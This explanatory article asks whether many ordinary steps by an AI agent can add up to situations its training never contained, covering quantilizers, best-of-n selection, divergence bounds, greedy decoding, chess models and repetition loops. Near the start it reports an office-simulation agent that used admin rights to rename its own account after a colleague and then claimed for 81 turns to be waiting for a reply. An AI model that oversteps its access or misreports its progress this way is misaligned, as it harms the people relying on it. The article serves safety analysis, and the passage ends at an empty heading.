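# Can ordinary actions take an AI agent to states its training never contained?

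## What exactly is being claimed?

Some researchers claim that many unremarkable actions by an AI agent can add up to situations and strategies that its training data never contained. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action (a shell command, a click, a message to a colleague), receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends or time runs out. The claim is a response to the argument that such an agent should do nothing very strange if each of its actions is the sort of thing the model learned from its training data. If the researchers are right, people who assess an agent's safety by checking only its individual actions will miss these new situations and strategies.

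Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an illustrative run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account in the company chat, and it used the user administration page to rename that account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Wang and colleagues write that "no single step is a familiar model error" and attribute the damage to how the steps connect.

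The *policy* in such a run is the rule, here a trained neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The *trajectory* is the whole series of actions and observations. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) gives the relation between the two, for a trajectory τ of T steps on a task x:

$$P(\tau) = w(x)\, p_0(o_0 \mid x) \prod_{t<T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

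Here w(x) is the probability that the task is x, and p₀ is the probability of the first observation. The history h_t holds the task and every action and observation up to step t. The policy π gives the probability of action a_t after that history, and E is the probability that the environment then returns observation o_{t+1}. The policy therefore supplies only one of the two factors inside the product. Because the history includes the agent's own earlier actions, the agent partly chooses the situations it later faces.

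The *horizon* is the number of steps, T in the formula. Published counts are hard to compare. For runs on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks, *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 187 steps, while *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports an average of 28, presumably because they covered different agents and defined a step differently. Some newer tasks are far longer by any count. The *SWE-Marathon* benchmark, which gives agents whole software projects with time limits of two to ten hours, has a median of 2,347 steps. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), one coding session with 27 user messages took an agent more than 1,000 steps. A long horizon gives an agent more opportunity to drift, but it doesn't measure how much the agent drifts. In the office run, for example, only two of the 98 actions changed anything outside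 the agent.

An action is *ordinary* if the policy gives it substantial probability in the agent's current situation. A *base policy* is a trusted or imitative policy from which we measure an agent's departures, such as a network that has learned only to copy human office workers. The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than negligible probability. The claim is that every action in a run can be within the base policy's support at that moment, even though the run reaches states or strategies outside the support of what the base policy would do over a full run.

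The office run illustrates this but does not prove it, because a record of an agent's actions does not show how probable each one was. Renaming its own account after the person it was looking for may well have been an unlikely choice.

### Learned habits and search

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, clearly states the optimistic position to which the claim is a response. Millidge distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. A direct optimiser works out each answer when it is needed, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves and replies before each turn. More computing time allows a deeper search, so its behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser learns a function from situations to good answers during training. Afterwards it only applies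 that function, in a single pass through the network that takes little compute.

According to Millidge, almost all contemporary machine learning is amortised in this sense, including reinforcement learning without planning. Reward changes the network during training. After training, the network repeats and generalises behaviour that brought reward before, rather than calculating which action would bring the most reward.

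The difference would remain even with unlimited computing power. Search would then find the best solution to the problem, whereas the learned function would become a perfect model of the solutions in its dataset. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. Today's internet contains people's speculation about what such a book might say, but not the book itself, so a better model of the internet would only imitate that speculation better.

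Millidge infers that the behaviour of amortised agents outside their training distribution "is likely to concentrate around previous behaviour". If so, and if unsafe outcomes have little weight in the training data, more computing power should make a system safer. The main remaining danger would be misgeneralisation, where the network wrongly assigns probability to dangerous behaviour.

In the post, Millidge expected advanced AI to be a hybrid, mostly amortised, but was "highly uncertain" even of that. On this account, a model that reasons step by step in writing is already doing a basic form of direct optimisation. Millidge also allowed that search might form across several passes through a network when the output of one pass becomes input to the next, and thought scratchpads and external memory would make this easier. This was a side remark in 2022, but an agent that keeps notes and rereads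 its own history now constantly uses its output as input.

Readers of the post raised further objections. One pointed out that engineers can build a direct optimiser on top of an amortised one by wrapping the model in a program that plans. Another doubted that scaling laws, which let researchers predict a model's performance on familiar data, support precise predictions about unfamiliar data. A third objection seems more damaging than either. A developer with abundant computing power will use much of it to give the agent more experience, and unless something rules them out, that experience will come to include the solutions a search would have found. The agent then learns to produce those solutions, so staying near the training data gives little reassurance.

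Even setting all this aside, the argument is incomplete for agents. It mainly concerns what a network does with a given input, the factor π(a | h) in the formula, and does not establish which histories h an agent's own actions will produce.

### A hundred steps at the 99th percentile

Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, gave the pessimistic answer in one sentence on the forum LessWrong, replying to the question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions a base policy would produce. This is meant to do better than the base policy without seeking the single highest-scoring action, which may score so well only because the score is flawed. The questioner asked why the agent should pick at random instead of taking the action at the 99th percentile.

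Steiner thought a 99th-percentile action was fine for a single choice, provided that most of the danger lies in the few actions above that point and that the 99th percentile is good enough for the job, as it would be for stacking blocks. But an agent that takes a hundred such actions in a row has not necessarily followed a 99th-percentile policy. A base policy produces a run from its own top 1% once in every hundred runs, but if the steps were independent, it would choose from its top 1% of actions at all 100 steps only once in 10²⁰⁰ runs. Steiner concluded that the results "quickly go off-distribution and end up somewhere new". The answer gives no derivation or experiment, so it is best read as a statement of the claim. Veedrac, another writer on LessWrong, reached a related worry through a thought experiment, and Osogami has a version about limits on each step.

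At each of its hundred steps, Steiner's agent mildly favours actions that score well, which pushes the whole run towards a higher score. But by the formula above, an exact copy of the base policy, acting in the same environment for the same number of steps, would have the same distribution over runs as the base policy. The claim therefore needs something to make the agent's distribution differ: selection by score (as in Steiner's case), small errors in the copy, a different environment, or a horizon longer than any in the training data.

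Steiner also thought that leaving the distribution was not simply bad, because people who want an AI to cure cancer want it to do something unlikely and can't also restrict it to likely things. They do lose the quantilizer's mathematical guarantee. Steiner suggested that moderation at each step might still have other benefits that "we don't quite understand yet".

### What counts as new

"Somewhere new" can mean an exact sequence of steps that nobody has recorded before, a new kind of state along the way, or a new strategy or outcome. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, and chess is a good example of how much they differ.

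Exact sequences are nearly always new. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games from an online database of about a billion games. They note that full coverage becomes extremely unlikely after about move 15, because there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Even if each player had just two plausible moves at every turn, fifteen moves a side would allow 2³⁰ different games, or about 1.07 billion, which is about the size of the database.

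In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Adam Karvonen checked this on a small model that had learned chess from millions of game records. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn. Yet 99.8% of the model's moves were legal, and it played at a rating of about 1300, the level of a modest amateur. Its games were still recognisable chess, with the usual captures, castlings and checkmates. Much the same must hold for agents. File names, timestamps and phrasing differ from run to run, so it is unsurprising that an agent's trajectory appears nowhere in its training data.

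Here, a *new state* is a situation of a kind that the training data do not contain, not just one that differs in some detail. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) applied this distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Before training their model, they removed every board with more pieces of one type than the starting set allows, such as three white queens, and every board on which one side's two bishops stand on squares of the same colour. Only 0.43% of the boards from real games met either condition, so chess players rarely reach new kinds of position, even though they constantly reach positions that past games do not contain.

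When a chess game leaves the kinds of positions in the filtered training data, it does so through ordinary moves. For example, a player can push a pawn to the last rank and promote it to a queen while the original queen is still on the board. Pushing and promoting pawns are both routine, but the filtered data contain no positions where one side has two queens.

The distinction matters because the model kept to the rules fairly well in new kinds of state but lost much of its skill. Mészáros and colleagues found that on unseen boards of familiar kinds, all of its moves were legal and 56% matched the first choice of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. On boards with surplus pieces, 97% were legal and 30% matched. On an artificial set with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal and 2% matched. The researchers chose these boards themselves, so the figures do not measure how often the model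 would reach such positions through its own play.

An agent can reach a new kind of state without using a new strategy or producing a new outcome. For example, a chess game with three queens on the board can still end in a standard checkmate. A strategy can also be new even when every state along the way is familiar. In the office run, chat windows and user administration pages were probably familiar to the model, but giving its own account the name of the person it had to find may well have been new.

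Harm is also separate from novelty. A cure for cancer, the goal in Steiner's example, would be a new and welcome outcome, and reaching it would very likely involve new states. An extra queen harms only the opponent. Harm can also occur without novelty. The agent in the simulated company made a familiar office mistake when it sent its question to the wrong colleague, and it then spent 81 turns waiting for the answer.

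## Can a run be unusual when every step in it is usual?

A run can be extremely unusual even if every step in it is usual. Heads is an ordinary result for one toss of a fair coin, but a hundred heads in a row has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰. Every other exact sequence of a hundred tosses is equally improbable, but a hundred heads stands out because fair coins practically never produce sequences that are nearly all heads. For an AI agent, the important question is whether anything makes unusual runs of usual steps more common than they would be under its base policy.

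Stringing steps together does not do this by itself. An exact copy of the base policy has the same distribution over runs, because every factor in the formula for P(τ) is the same. If office workers accidentally delete a shared folder in one run out of 10,000, a network that copies them perfectly does so equally often, provided it does the same jobs in the same software for the same number of steps. This is the best case for the optimist, and the argument is valid under its assumptions.

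The same reasoning gives a measure of how far an imperfect copy departs from the original. Let P be the base policy's distribution over runs and P′ the agent's. The KL divergence between them is

$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P'}\left[\ln \frac{P'(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats, and a divergence of d nats means roughly that a typical run of the agent is eᵈ times as probable under the agent's policy as under the base policy.

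If both policies face the same tasks and the same environment, the factors for these cancel from the ratio. What remains is the product of π′(a | h)/π(a | h) over the steps, where π′ is the agent's policy and π the base policy. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging gives the chain rule:

$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t<T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim P'}\Big[D\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

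The divergence of whole runs is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. This is a textbook result, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states its general form. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies it to whole documents and uses the total to bound how well any test can distinguish a model's writing from real documents. If the divergence is zero at every step, the total is zero and no test can tell the two apart.

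The sum is taken over histories the agent itself produces, so a change at one step affects it directly at that step and indirectly by changing the situations in which later steps begin. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects for a language model that they nudged towards higher-scoring text. For small nudges and a fixed length, ignoring the indirect effect adds only a second-order error to the estimate of how the divergence responds. Their bound on that error adds up over all later positions, so it loosens as the text gets longer, and it gives no assurance about large nudges.

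Small differences between the agent's policy and the base policy can add up over a run. If the two diverge by 0.01 nats per step, they diverge by 1 nat over 100 steps and by about 23.5 nats over 2,347 steps, the median run length in SWE-Marathon. A typical run of that length is then more than ten billion times as probable under the agent's policy as under the base policy.

### What can make the runs differ

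There are five possible causes of a difference, and a real agent may be subject to all of them at once:

- The agent favours some actions at every step, either because training rewarded them or because a program picks the best of several proposals. This is a tilt.
- The copy is imperfect. Its errors add up in the chain rule, and they can also lead the agent into histories where it makes larger errors.
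- The environment has changed since the base policy's data were collected. The environment's factors then no longer cancel, and each observation adds a term of its own. If new software returns a message that the old software never could, the divergence is infinite, even for an unchanged policy.
- The runs are longer, or there are more of them. An accident with a chance of one in 10,000 at each step happens in about 1% of runs of 100 steps and 21% of runs of 2,347 steps. Longer runs may also continue past the point where the demonstrations end, which leaves nothing to copy. Making more runs doesn't change the distribution, but a one-in-a-million run has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in a million attempts.
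- Someone keeps the runs that turned out well and drops the others. The best of 1,000 runs is, by the chosen measure, something the base policy manages about once in 1,000 attempts, even if no action in it would have attracted attention.

The tilt is the easiest of these to calculate, because theorists have studied agents that apply a tilt of a known size.

### A quantilizer that chooses once

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. The quantilizer is meant to guard against flawed scores. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

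The "best fraction q" consists of the highest-scoring actions that together hold a fraction q of the base policy's probability. The quantilizer picks among them in proportion to their probability under the base policy. When q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action that the base policy could take.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the property on which the safety argument rests. A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base policy does. Actions outside the best fraction drop to zero, and those inside share out the whole probability where before they shared only q of it. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution over actions, its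 expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]$$

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the base policy's. If the base policy would delete the shared folder in one choice out of 10,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one out of 1,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful, and no matter how the score is wrong. The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions score in the top 10%.

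This guarantee holds for hidden harms of any size as long as the base policy's average harm is finite, though that average has to be small for the guarantee to be useful. A reader's comment on the online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, which seems mistaken. Carey shows that the guarantee does fail if an action can be better than its score by an unlimited amount. A few extremely good but low-scoring actions could then offset many harmful ones in the base policy's average, and a quantilizer might discard the good actions and keep the harmful ones.

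### A hundred choices in a row

Now let the agent quantilize separately at each of 100 steps, again with q = 0.1. Each step can multiply the probability of the action taken by up to ten. For a whole run, the factors multiply:

$$P'(\tau) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tau)}{q^{100}} = 10^{100}\,P(\tau)$$

A run can reach this limit. For example, an agent might face a lock with a hundred dials, each with ten digits, where opening the lock does damage. The base policy sets every dial at random. The score happens to rank the correct digit highest on each dial, so the quantilizer always chooses it. Each of those digits had a probability of 10% under the base policy, so a person checking one dial at a time would find nothing odd. But the base policy opens the lock only once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, and the quantilizer opens it every time. Steiner's hundred actions at the 99th percentile have the same problem, with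 a smaller q.

The opposite extreme is a hundred unrelated emails. Suppose each could contain a harmful mistake, no mistake makes another one worse, and sending one email doesn't change the situation in which the agent writes the next. The total harm is then the sum of a hundred separate harms. The bound of ten applies to each, so it also applies to the total. If the base policy averages one harmful email per hundred runs, the quantilizer averages at most ten.

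Both calculations use the same agent and the same q, and differ only in how the steps interact. If a harm requires three particular steps together, and none of the agent's other steps affects it, the factor is at most 10³. The exponent is therefore the number of choices that affect the harm, which may be far smaller than the number of steps in the run.

The worst-case factor can also be larger than it first appears, because actions change later states. If the agent widens its own access rights early in a run, a cleanup command at step 60 that would have been harmless under the old rights could delete other people's files. Up to 60 choices helped make that command harmful, so the worst-case factor is 10⁶⁰, not the ten it would be if only the command itself mattered.

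Real work presumably falls between the email example and the lock example. Agents spend many steps reading files or running commands that they can easily undo, and few actions in the simulated office run changed anything outside the agent. But changes to passwords, access rights and files persist, and later steps build on them. The mathematics doesn't determine how many steps interact in a given job. A factor of 10¹⁰⁰ shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but it isn't an estimate of the danger.

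According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces a series of choices. They also do badly where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected value, and they work well only with a good base policy.

### Choosing whole runs

One remedy is to treat an entire run as a single choice, which brings the factor back to ten. Carey does this, noting that for a task with many steps, the "action" in the theory has to be a whole policy.

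An agent that picks from the top 10% of the base policy's whole runs gains much less than one that picks from the top 10% of actions at every step. Suppose each action's score is its percentile among the base policy's actions, the steps are independent, and a run's score is the average over its 100 steps. Picking from the top 10% at every step gives an average score of 95, which is more than 15 standard deviations above the base policy's mean run score. Picking from the top 10% of whole runs gives an average of only about 55, because good and bad actions largely cancel out over 100 steps.

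Carey tested quantilizers of whole runs on three small simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. An agent trained to maximise the points leaned forward and fell over. Carey had people steer the robot through 3,835 demonstration runs, and trained the strictest quantilizer to imitate only the top 1% by score. This quantilizer did substantially better at the real aim than an agent that imitated all the runs.

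On the other two tasks, a car between two hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising agent on all three. These results modestly support quantilizing whole runs as an alternative to maximising a flawed score, but only one of the three tasks gives a reason to prefer it to copying the demonstrators.

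*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is more pessimistic, arguing that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the same extent that it is more powerful. A model that imitates a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Moving away from that model also takes a lot of computation, since drawing one sample from the top fraction q takes about 1/q attempts.

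Developers have a reason to choose step by step, because it takes far fewer attempts than choosing among whole runs. Keeping only the top 10% at each step takes about ten attempts and adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of divergence from the base policy. Over 100 steps, a thousand attempts therefore add 230 nats. To get the same divergence by choosing among whole runs, a developer would need about 10¹⁰⁰ runs. However, a developer who chooses step by step gives up the whole-run guarantee.

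### The best of four, a hundred times

Best-of-n sampling is a common, simple relative of quantilization. A program draws n proposals from the base policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the winner beats a fresh sample from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. With four proposals that limit is 80%, so the preference at each step is mild.

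They also prove a limit on the divergence of a single choice:

$$D(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi) \;\le\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by giving each possible proposal a rank u between 0 and 1, spread evenly under the base policy. The highest rank among n draws falls below u only if all n ranks do, which has probability uⁿ. The highest rank therefore has density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw from the base policy. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of these densities gives the formula.

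For n = 4 the limit is ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats. By the chain rule, a hundred such choices add at most about 64 nats, and they take 400 proposals. With one choice among whole runs, the same formula reaches 64 nats only at about 10²⁸ runs. Engineers already select in stages to save samples. Beirami and colleagues note that picking the best continuation one block of text at a time generally achieves a similar balance of score and divergence with a tenth as many samples as choosing among whole responses.

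The 64 nats are an upper limit, and earlier papers were wrong to treat the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show this with a base policy that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most choose the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. With this policy, choosing the best of four adds 0.46 nats per step, or 46 over a hundred steps.

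A confident base policy leaves even less to select from. Suppose it takes one action 99% of the time and a better-scoring alternative 1% of the time. All four proposals are then usually the same, so choosing the best of four raises the alternative's share from 1% to only about 4%, and a hundred steps add only 2.5 nats. The effect of selection therefore depends heavily on how evenly the base policy spreads its probability across actions.

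KL divergence is an average, and the worst case for a particular run is more extreme. An action has n chances to appear among n proposals, so best-of-n can raise its probability by a factor of at most n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds that agree with this, for a family of measures ranging from the average to the worst case. With four proposals at each of a hundred steps, a run's probability can rise by a factor of at most 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. As with the quantilizer, a harm reaches that limit only if it depends on all the steps together.

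### What a large divergence leaves open

Two agents can diverge equally from the base policy and end up in different places. Suppose the base policy takes a hundred steps, each left or right with equal probability. It typically finishes about 10 steps from its start. An agent that takes the best of four proposals, with a score that always favours moving right, finishes about 88 steps to the right. If the score instead favours right and left on alternate steps, the agent finishes about 5 steps from its start, closer than the base policy does. Both agents diverge from the base policy by 46 nats. A tilt carries an agent far only if it keeps pushing in a consistent direction or pushes the agent into situations from which it doesn't return.

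A large divergence can even have no visible effect on the result. If programmers write "color" and "colour" equally often in their comments, an agent that copies them but always writes "colour" will have diverged by 69 nats after a hundred comments containing the word. That is more than the limit for the best of four, yet the program runs exactly the same. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* includes the general rule that divergence cannot grow when an observer sees only some function of the run. It can shrink to zero, as it does here for someone who checks only whether the program works.

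A visible difference is not necessarily harmful. Suppose the same programmers test their changes half the time and an agent tests every change. After a hundred changes, the agent is again 69 nats away from them, but most employers would be pleased with the extra testing.

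## Does taking the likeliest action each time keep a model close to its data?

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Heads is the likeliest result of every toss, so the likeliest run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 in 10²³. Any particular run of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 10²⁸ such runs and only one run of 100 heads, so a real record of 100 tosses nearly always has between 45 and 75 heads. An agent that imitated the coin by choosing heads every time would make the likeliest choice at each step but produce a record unlike any in its data.

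*Sharpening* means choosing a policy's likelier actions more often than the policy itself would. The usual way to sharpen a language model is low-temperature sampling. Before each choice, a program raises the probability of every option to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid h)^{1/\tau}}$$

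At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5 the coin comes up heads 69% of the time, and at 0.1, 98% of the time. In the limit of zero temperature, the program always takes the most likely option, which is called greedy decoding. By the chain rule, a greedy choice of an option with probability p adds ln(1/p) nats of divergence. For the coin, that is 0.51 nats per toss, or 51 nats over 100 tosses, slightly more than choosing the best of four added in the two-option example.

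For the coin, sharpening each toss also favours the likeliest whole run, because the tosses are independent. When earlier choices affect later ones, sharpening each choice can favour a less likely run. Suppose a policy chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it picks evenly among six continuations, and after B it always continues the same way. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a run of probability 10%, although the run through B has a probability of 40%. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low-temperature sampling generally differs from sharpening whole runs. Low-temperature sampling favours options with many unlikely continuations over options with a few likely ones, so it can lead a model into a dead end. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the samplers it tests for whole-run sharpening are inaccurate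 at realistic computing budgets.

### Better chess than any player in the data

Sharpening can take a model beyond its data in a good way. Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, called ChessFormers, with 50 million parameters each, on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The players in each model's training games were rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

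The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. They had rated those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by playing them against bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks its likeliest move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit at any temperature.

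Imitation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all players contribute equally to the data in every position, a perfect copy of the pool scores the players' average, which can't exceed the best player's score. The improvement comes from sharpening, or favoring the likeliest moves, which works like a vote. Suppose two players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one loses a knight and the other loses a bishop. In their pooled games, the best move has a 40% share and each blunder has 30%, so a greedy model, which takes the likeliest move, always plays the best one.

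The players can also be good at different things. Suppose each of ten players plays perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. In a position with 30 legal moves, only one of which is best, the best move makes up 13% of the players' choices and each other move makes up 3%. The greedy model therefore plays perfectly in every position.

Both examples depend on the players making different mistakes. If both players in the first example lost the knight 60% of the time, the greedy model would lose it every time. Zhang and colleagues think a lack of diversity explains why the third model failed to exceed its limit. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does. They checked positions with more than 100 recorded moves and found that the players'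 choices varied most in the data limited to 1000 and least in the data limited to 1500.

This is fairly weak evidence, since it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur. None of the three models got much beyond 1500, so the results could also reflect a limit on what a network of this size can learn from written moves. A small simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives the diversity explanation some independent support. Five artificial experts labelled data with errors of adjustable size, and the model trained on those labels beat the best expert when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, used simulated experts with different knowledge and also found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its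 sources.

The gains from lowering the temperature were concentrated in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model limited to 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001, and for each of its moves they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning was on average 2.15 percentage points higher for the move it played than for the alternatives. The gain was more than five points in some positions, but small in many others. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. In one example, White has pinned a black rook against the queen, and every move but one loses heavily. The model settles on that move as the temperature falls.

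### Worse text than any in the data

In older language models, by contrast, greedy decoding often led to repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens (words or parts of words). They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. By this measure, 73.66% of the passages produced by greedy decoding were repetitive, compared with 0.22% of those sampled at a temperature of 1 and 0.28% of those written by humans.

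A related method called beam search, which keeps several of the likeliest partial texts at each step, also produced loops. In a story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

Holtzman and colleagues also measured GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. It was 12.38 for human text and 1.50 for greedy text. Like the run of 100 heads, the greedy text was too predictable to be typical. Greedy decoding added about 0.41 nats (ln 1.5) per token, or 81 nats over a full passage.

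Sampling at a temperature of 1 didn't reproduce human text either. It avoided loops, but its perplexity was 22.73 and the text was often incoherent. One passage about stranded whales included an invented animal, the "umidauda". GPT-2 gave too much total probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. Lowering the temperature removed some of the resulting errors but made the text more repetitive.

Researchers disagree about why the loops occur. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that natural text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubt that better models of the usual kind would solve the problem. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) instead blame the training objective. They found that models trained with it give repeated text more probability than human writing warrants. When they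 changed the objective to penalise repeats, even greedy decoding became less repetitive.

The coin has no memory, so greedy decoding produces heads forever, even from a perfect model of the coin. But a writer who has just written the same sentence twice rarely writes it a third time. A perfect model of that writer would give the third copy a low probability, and greedy decoding would choose something else. Sharpening alone therefore explains why greedy text is bland, but a model that starts repeating sentences has probably also learned some of the probabilities wrongly.

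Once a model is in a loop, it may stay there without making another error. Holtzman and colleagues found that for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones, each repetition made the next more probable. Some documents repeat a phrase many times, so a model trained on them may be correct to give a high probability to a long repetition continuing.

### How much current models still loop

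Loops became a problem again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several open models problems from an American high school mathematics contest. Every model looped at low temperatures, but the loops largely disappeared at higher ones. With greedy decoding, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

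Models also loop at their normal settings, though mostly on tasks that provoke it. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 700 such tasks, including long division to hundreds of digits and puzzles with many nested steps. With extended reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. The highest rate was 23% among models tested through companies' online services and 62% among open models. Claude and Gemini never looped on two standard sets of hard questions. Their developers have since replaced both models, so these rates may not hold for the newest ones.

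Newer open models still have the problem. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 0.7. When they asked the smallest one to list the 88 constellations, it fell into a loop in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". On a separate set of list requests, four Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 answers. Changing a small number of components inside the networks reduced that to 12, which suggests that the loops come at least partly from what the models learned, not only from the sampling method.

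Model developers now steer users away from low temperatures. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that companies usually suggest 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends 1.0 and says that lower temperatures may cause looping. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google ignores any temperature a user sets. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it too, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

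Developers can sharpen a model without changing its temperature, however. As *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains, they can train it on its own preferred answers, which builds the sharpening into the network. The model can then favour its likelier answers even at a temperature of 1.

### Why the same rule helps in one case and hurts in the other

Another experiment by Pipis and colleagues suggests why ChessFormer and GPT-2 had such different results when both followed the same rule at each step. They trained a small network on walks through a maze-like graph. Each walk began at a start point, moved to a junction with five exits, and followed one of them towards a goal. At every point, the training walks took the correct next step 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly and always took the likeliest step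 would reach the goal without turning back.

The network had difficulty learning which exit was correct. A network that can't distinguish the five exits divides the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back to the start still has 30%, so it becomes the most likely action. In the experiment, the greedy network went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking an exit at random.

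Sharpening favours the action with the highest probability, which may be the best option or merely the easiest one to learn. In chess, this was the good move, because all the players contributed to its probability while their blunders were spread across many moves. At the junction, the probability of making progress was split among five exits, so sharpening favoured the single useless action. An agent that is unsure which of several repairs will fix a program might similarly keep rerunning the tests.

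Raising the temperature helps a network escape such loops, but doesn't correct what it has learned. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes included wrong exits, the network at a temperature of 1 still took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect copy.

### What is new in each case

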